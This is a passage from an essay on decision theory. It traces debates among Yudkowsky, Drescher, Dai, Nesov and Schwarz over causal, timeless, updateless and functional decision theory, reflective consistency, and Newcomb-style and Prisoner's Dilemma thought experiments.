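| Hybrid | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

The CDT agent underestimates the value of TDT by $980,000. An Omega that examined the agent at 6 a.m. could work out what the agent would install an hour later, and would have filled the box if that was TDT. As Arbital points out, both Omegas expect to meet the same code at 9 a.m. The CDT agent can know this too, but it still does not count the earlier prediction as an effect of rewriting itself.

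The agent will likewise cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made after 7 a.m. but defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone also rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and ends up with identical code. With Dai's payoffs, the agent and the earlier clone each get 1 instead of 5.

An agent running the hybrid has no reason to replace it. Suppose it reconsiders at 8:30. It still regards the 6 a.m. prediction as fixed, so switching to one-boxing against the first Omega would seem to cost it $1,000. Against the second Omega, it reasons like a TDT agent and treats the 8 a.m. prediction as depending on its logical output, so switching to two-boxing would seem to cost it $979,000. To an ordinary CDT agent at 8:30, two-boxing against the second Omega would look $1,000 better, because its dividing line is always the present moment and the 8 a.m. scan would now be in the past. The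 hybrid's dividing line stays at 7 a.m. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, which is named after a nickname for the hybrid, any agents the hybrid builds will keep that line too.

A TDT agent offered the same rewrite would treat both predictions as dependent on its logical output. It would value TDT at $1,980,000 and the hybrid at $1,001,000, so it would keep TDT. Both procedures are fixed points, and an agent's starting theory determines which one it reaches.

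Drescher's consistency check does not exclude the hybrid. Taking two boxes from the first Omega is consistent with everything the agent knows, including that this Omega is accurate and has probably left box B empty. The check applies only to the winning option, but the agent's mistake, if it is one, concerns what would have happened if it had installed TDT. Extending the check to the losing options would not help, because once an agent knows that it maximizes, supposing that it takes an inferior action contradicts something it knows. It would again have to decide which facts to set aside. Replacing the repetition with the check would not help either, because the CDT agent chooses the hybrid on the first pass.

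A procedure can easily approve of itself. Arbital gives the example of "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent that used it to choose between Alphabetical, Causal and Logical Decision Theory would choose Alphabetical.

### The human starting point and Drescher's reply

If the starting theory matters, ordinary human judgement is an obvious choice. Yudkowsky asked Drescher whether he thought, reasoning from common sense, that an agent should ever use facts that TDT or UDT ignores, or ignore facts that they use. If Drescher thought not, and either theory was reflectively consistent, that theory would be the fixed point of MCDT for an agent that started from ordinary judgement. Yudkowsky added that this could not be true yet, because both theories were incomplete. Neither specified which of two agents' decisions comes logically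 first, or how to choose a conditional strategy against an opponent who is also choosing one.

Dai had raised a case of this kind in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega has two TDT programs and asks you to submit a third. It shows them your program's source code, then picks two of the three to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. If picked, each of Omega's programs is equally likely to face yours or the other TDT program, so cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. Defecting is worth 1, because both possible opponents would defect. Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and your CDT program gets 6 if Omega picks it, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. Dai concluded that even a TDT agent would submit a CDT program, and that TDT was not reflectively consistent.

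Yudkowsky answered that his claim of consistency did not cover this case, because Omega's programs respond to how your program decides as well as what it decides. The programs might also resolve to defect against a CDT program to discourage you from submitting one. But you might resolve to submit one anyway, and TDT had no rule for which side must take the other's resolution as given.

Vladimir Nesov, who helped develop UDT, did not want to become a TDT agent either. He thought that such an agent would modify itself toward UDT, much as a CDT agent would modify itself toward TDT. He considered UDT reflectively consistent "pretty much by definition", but thought that for this reason it gave an agent little guidance on how to choose its strategy. Researchers still study which properties agents retain when they modify themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches such results for several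 versions of UDT.

Another difficulty with starting from human judgement is that people disagree about Newcomb's problem. A committed two-boxer who applied MCDT might well reach the hybrid, and someone with Yudkowsky's intuitions might reach TDT.

In his reply to the post, Drescher called MCDT "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct", and said that TDT struck him as more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. But he kept the idea behind MCDT, and still wanted to compare the different kinds of counterfactual reasoning using some criterion that would show which was correct, and why.

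Such a criterion could give people a reason to adopt TDT even after a predictor has examined them. The agent at 7 a.m. is in this position with respect to the first Omega, and CDT gives that agent no reason to change. Drescher assumed that human decision-making is flexible enough for an argument to change which counterfactuals a person uses. If it is not, he wrote, "we can't necessarily get there from here".

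Drescher also did not think that acquiring the right disposition in advance would be enough. He argued in another discussion that unless the disposition removes the later choice, you still need a reason to act on it when the time comes, and it is hard to see why that reason should depend on whether you cultivated the disposition beforehand. He pointed out that a predictor might have examined the universe before you were born, or before humans evolved, and that even then someone who takes one box can expect to do better.

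Drescher also came to doubt that a theory's endorsement of itself is evidence for it. A later exchange concerned a problem in which the agent can simulate its predictor. In this problem, a UDT agent treats the prediction as independent of its decision. Drescher replied that this might be the right notion of dependence, but that UDT's endorsement of it was "insufficient reason to agree". He eventually told another LessWrong participant that he considered both the decision theory in *Good and Real* and the metacircular approach inadequate, and was rethinking the subject from the beginning.

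## Reflective consistency in the 2010 paper and the objections to it

The alphabetical agent shows that a procedure can choose itself and still be bad. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky considers the opposite case, in which an agent would prefer a different procedure to its own. He defines this condition, which the 2009 post mentions only in passing, and works out in which problems it should count against an agent.

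### Agents that wish for a different algorithm

Some agents plan one thing and later choose another, even though they learn nothing in between that changes the payoffs. Yudkowsky invented a problem called Newcomb's Soda in which EDT agents do this. You are about to drink one of two sodas in a blind trial, with an equal chance of each. Chocolate Soda gives people a desire for chocolate ice cream that they can't notice, and everyone who drinks it receives $1,000,000 when the trial ends. Vanilla Soda gives people a similar desire for vanilla, and they receive nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and eating vanilla earns you $1,000. Among earlier subjects who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

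When the ice cream arrives, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. If it could commit before drinking the soda, its commitment would be no evidence about which soda it will get. It would then value chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000, and commit to vanilla. Yet eating vanilla pays the same whenever the agent decides to do it.

Yudkowsky put this problem and Newcomb's to four friends who had not heard of either. All four settled on vanilla, and three of them took one box. An EDT agent would take one box and eat chocolate, and a CDT agent would take both boxes and eat vanilla, so neither theory matches the choices of those three. He admits the sample is small.

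Yudkowsky generalizes this kind of conflict into reflective inconsistency, in which an agent wishes it had a different algorithm. For example, a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow would rather have code that takes one box. He knew of no formal way to compare algorithms in general, so he could demonstrate the inconsistency only in particular problems.

Reflective inconsistency doesn't prove that an agent is irrational, and Yudkowsky gives his own counterexample, the Alphabetical Box. Box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose by taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It monitors your thoughts, so it won't be satisfied if you take box A because you worked out that this saves her. An agent that maximizes expected utility and can edit its own code would therefore add an exception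 for this occasion. Yudkowsky does not think this shows anything wrong with maximizing expected utility, since the superintelligence is rewarding one way of thinking. He needed a rule to separate such problems from fair ones.

### Which problems count

Under his rule, the mechanism that produces the payoffs in a decision-determined problem may respond to only one property of the agent, its "decision-type", meaning what it chooses in some decision that it definitely faces during the problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies because Omega fills box B according to the agent's decision-type, which also determines which boxes the agent takes. Nozick's original version does not qualify, because in a footnote he had the predictor leave box B empty for anyone it expected to choose by tossing a coin. The smoking lesion also fails to qualify, because a gene affects the outcome.

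CDT is suited to a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined. In these problems, the mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. No algorithm does better than CDT on these problems, and a CDT agent has no reason to want a different one. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but Newcomb's problem is only decision-determined, because Omega responds to a choice the agent has yet to make.

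A causal decision theorist can object that the wider class is unfair, since decisions are meant to work through their effects. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver wants to know whether he will get $100 for a rescue that costs him $20 in food and petrol, and he isn't trying to penalize any theory of rationality. If he can read the hitchhiker's face even slightly better than chance, CDT assigns slightly wrong values to the options. Yudkowsky concedes that real hitchhikers also blush for reasons unrelated to what they will decide, so he calls such cases decision-contaminated.

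### How Reena becomes Gloria

Gloria is an agent that Yudkowsky constructs to do well on decision-determined problems. She receives a complete description of the problem, calculates the expected payoff for each decision-type, and makes the decision with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, she therefore takes one box. She need not believe that her act affects what is in the box, and she could be a short computer program. Since the payoffs for each decision-type are the same for everybody, no other agent can expect to do better, and Gloria never wishes for a different algorithm.

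Reena is a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions. If she learns that she will face a Newcomblike problem, but not which one, she cannot commit to a particular act, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If such problems might arise without warning, she will extend the resolution to every decision-determined problem she meets. The two already make the same choices on action-determined problems, so Yudkowsky concludes that Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

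That conclusion is too strong, because Reena values her resolution for its effects on future predictions. The agent that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. still took both boxes from the Omega that had scanned it at 6. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes this partial conversion, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the result "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Reena becomes Gloria only if she makes her resolution before anyone has made a prediction about her.

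Later in the paper, Yudkowsky describes the same limit as a causal agent's "blind spot" about predictions already made. He imagines a black hole heading for Earth. Box A holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and box B holds either nothing or a device that works 99% of the time. The agent choosing on humanity's behalf is a strict causalist, and the predictor has already left. The agent agrees that it would have been better to change its algorithm earlier, or to have become the kind of agent that changes its algorithm at moments like this, but it thinks it is now too late for either. Yudkowsky sees hope of persuading the agent only if it has conflicting intuitions, as people do, because you could then appeal to another principle it finds plausible, such as that a prudent agent should never do worse because it has more options. CDT violates this principle, since a CDT agent that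 expects to face Newcomb's problem would pay to have the option of taking both boxes removed.

### Adding decisions to the graph

Gloria relies on somebody else to tell her how payoffs depend on decision-types. A TDT agent has to work this out from a causal graph, and the paper defends the post's graphs in more detail. It supports the calculator argument with a bet. Two distant calculators will multiply 678 by 987, and you think the answer is equally likely to be 669,186 or 669,168. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that the first showed 669,186 and the second 669,168. A bet that paid $100 in that event would then be a bargain at ten cents, but nobody sensible would buy it, because they would expect the displays to match. Yudkowsky gives the product its own variable, claiming only that our uncertainty about it follows the same rules as our uncertainty about causes.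 He denies that this makes the product a thing that acts on calculators.

He also argues that a graph should show what causes the agent's decision. Experimenters' decisions have causes too, which is why medical researchers assign patients by coin toss, but the usual reading of Pearl has an experimenter's intervention enter the graph from outside. If a researcher chooses when to wet a pavement, he may wait for the rain to stop, and the wet pavement will then be correlated with the weather.

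The paper illustrates a decision computed in two places with Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., run the copy through the whole experiment, and fill box B only if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Barring a hardware fault, the prediction cannot be wrong, yet nothing Andy does can affect the box. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer philosophers who call Newcomb's problem impossible. He gives no method for assigning probabilities to the results of computations, and suggests that for the time being one could "ask a human mathematician".

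### Rachel's reply

The philosopher James Joyce had already defended the causalist in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. In Joyce's example, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of each person he expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the million, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets only that. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type, Rachel admits that she does but denies that her choice was a mistake. The psychologist had recognised her as someone who takes the money and had not given her the million, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Joyce writes that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

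Joyce separates the question of what type of person it would be good to be from the question of what to do, given the type you are. He can therefore agree that Rachel is reflectively inconsistent but deny that it matters. Yudkowsky needs the same distinction for the Alphabetical Box, where it would be good to be an alphabetizer even though maximizing expected utility is still rational.

Yudkowsky replies that the two cases differ in what the agent wishes to change. The alphabetizer's reward depends on how it thinks, whereas Irene's depends only on her refusing the money, whatever her reasons, and Rachel could refuse it too. In his view, Rachel treats her own decision as a fixed trait, like a gene. He does not call her irrational, and claims only to have shown that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones. Rachel can accept that and still take the money,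 because her type has already influenced the psychologist by the time she chooses. To persuade her, Yudkowsky would need her to accept Gloria's rule, which she rejects, that a choice should take account of everything that depends on what sort of chooser she is, including earlier predictions.

### Testing TDT by the same standard

In Dai's three-program game, where a CDT submission earns 6 and a TDT submission earns 5, TDT agents appear to want a different algorithm. Dai pointed out in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the same happens if the agent plays in person. If the stakes were high enough, a TDT agent that could rewrite itself would become one that defects. Omega's two programs cannot rewrite themselves, so the agent's decision to rewrite itself would not imply that they do the same.

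Yudkowsky's defence, that the game falls outside the relevant class of problems, is correct under the 2010 definition, because the payoff for the same act depends on the algorithm that chose it. A CDT player who defects gets 6, while a TDT player who defects gets 1, because Omega's programs then defect too. But the defence is a large concession. The other players in Dai's game read the decider's code, and according to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a key goal of theories like TDT was to outperform CDT when another agent can do that or otherwise predict the decider's behaviour.

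Yudkowsky also doubted that many agents could profit in this way. He asked who had submitted the two TDT programs if submitting a CDT program is always sensible. Designers who all reason as Dai does will all submit defectors, and each will get 1. Defection benefits only a small group whose reasoning the others do not share, and you cannot join such a group on purpose, because everyone with the same motive will try to join it too. He described his understanding of these issues as "still shaky".

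Extra computing power can also hurt an agent. Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn and the second can simulate the first completely. Once the second player knows the first one's move, it has no remaining uncertainty that could correlate their choices, so it may defect. The first player expects this and defects as well, and each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would get if both cooperated. In April 2010 Drescher reduced such cases to a simpler problem known as "agent simulates predictor".

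Nesov argued that TDT is not reflectively consistent by the updateless standard because of how it handles new information. In a scenario he devised, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, a TDT agent takes the result as given, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses, even though before the toss it would prefer to have an algorithm that pays. A UDT agent never revises its weights on the two outcomes, so it pays.

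Yudkowsky's definition excludes this case as well, because on heads you never face the decision that Omega responds to. But applied that strictly, it also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, since a hitchhiker left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. It excludes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see the contents of box B before choosing, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. Yet Yudkowsky writes that any reflectively consistent theory would leave the extra thousand behind in that version.

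### Drescher's digit of pi

When a TDT agent supposes that its logical output is different, it must also change every other computation that depends on that output. Drescher asked what "depends" means. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets you infer new facts about the output of D. In February 2010, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, Drescher posted *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* to show that this definition counts too many computations as dependent.

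Drescher's example is another transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor simulates you to find out whether you would take only the large box if you saw $1,000,000 in it. It also computes a digit of pi so far along that you can only give it a 10% chance of being zero. It fills the large box if either you would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. You look and see that the large box is full.

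You can now infer that the digit is zero if you take both boxes and not zero if you take one. By Yudkowsky's test, a digit of pi therefore depends on your decision. When a TDT agent supposes that it takes both boxes, it also supposes that the digit is zero and the box is still full, so it values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. If it also wanted the digit to be zero, it would have another reason to take both, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi. Agents who would take one box find the million in 90% of such games and average about $900,000, while agents who would take both find it in 10% and average $101,000. The predictor does not favour any algorithm, so Yudkowsky could not set this case aside as he had Dai's game.

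In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky proposed a repair. If an agent learns something by observing an object that its decision has already affected, it should keep that knowledge in the causal graph and not use it for logical inference. The simulation and the digit then each have an arrow to the box, so surgery on the decision changes the simulation and the box but leaves the digit alone. He admitted that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc", but it solved another problem. If Omega tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, the rule stops you from concluding that the paper would cooperate if you did.

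Drescher doubted that the two kinds of knowledge could be separated. For example, if a theorem-proving program reports that a conjecture is true, you have learned a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. He thought that making the rule precise would require solving the whole problem of which facts to hold fixed and which to vary when you suppose an action, which was the problem his A6 puzzle had begun with.

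### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky later developed functional decision theory (FDT) with Nate Soares. Like TDT, FDT reasons about the logical output of the agent's decision procedure, but it treats what the agent has already observed differently. Even if the agent can see a million dollars in a transparent box, it evaluates two-boxing by supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. This makes FDT closer to UDT than TDT is.

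The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a blackmailer can ruin you but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. FDT says to refuse, because a blackmailer would probably not have targeted someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. Yudkowsky had answered this type of argument in 2010, when he wrote that people who reject a theory because its choices look absurd under their current theory can never change theories. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

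Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. If both kinds of agent face a full transparent box, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. If the box is empty, the CDT agent is again $1,000 ahead. FDT agents do better only if we count which situations each agent is likely to face. He thinks it reasonable to count this when it results from the agent's own dispositions, but he points out that FDT goes further. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have children, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and lives better.

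The 2010 rule would exclude this case. The father's choice matches the son's only if the son also follows FDT, so a son who follows FDT and one who doesn't are related differently to the father's choice, even if they make the same choice. But the rule would exclude a Prisoner's Dilemma against a fixed TDT program for the same reason, and TDT's supporters hoped to gain by cooperating in games of that kind.

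Defenders of FDT also have to say which events depend on the same computation as the choice. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* discusses a critic's example in which some physical state both makes people tend to take one box and causes money to be in the box. The defender agrees that FDT recommends two-boxing here, because the choice and the money do not depend on the same function. The critic then changes the example so that another agent looks at the physical state and puts in the money if it indicates a one-boxer. If FDT now recommends one-boxing, its advice depends on whether the state leads to the money through something that counts as a prediction.

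Schwarz's more technical objection concerns the supposition itself. FDT is a mathematical function with a fixed output for each input, so supposing that it gives a different output means supposing something mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares flagged how to handle such suppositions as their main open question. Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, which could easily be true. Gloria does something close to this with decision-types. She needs no impossible suppositions, but only because someone has already told her what happens to each type.
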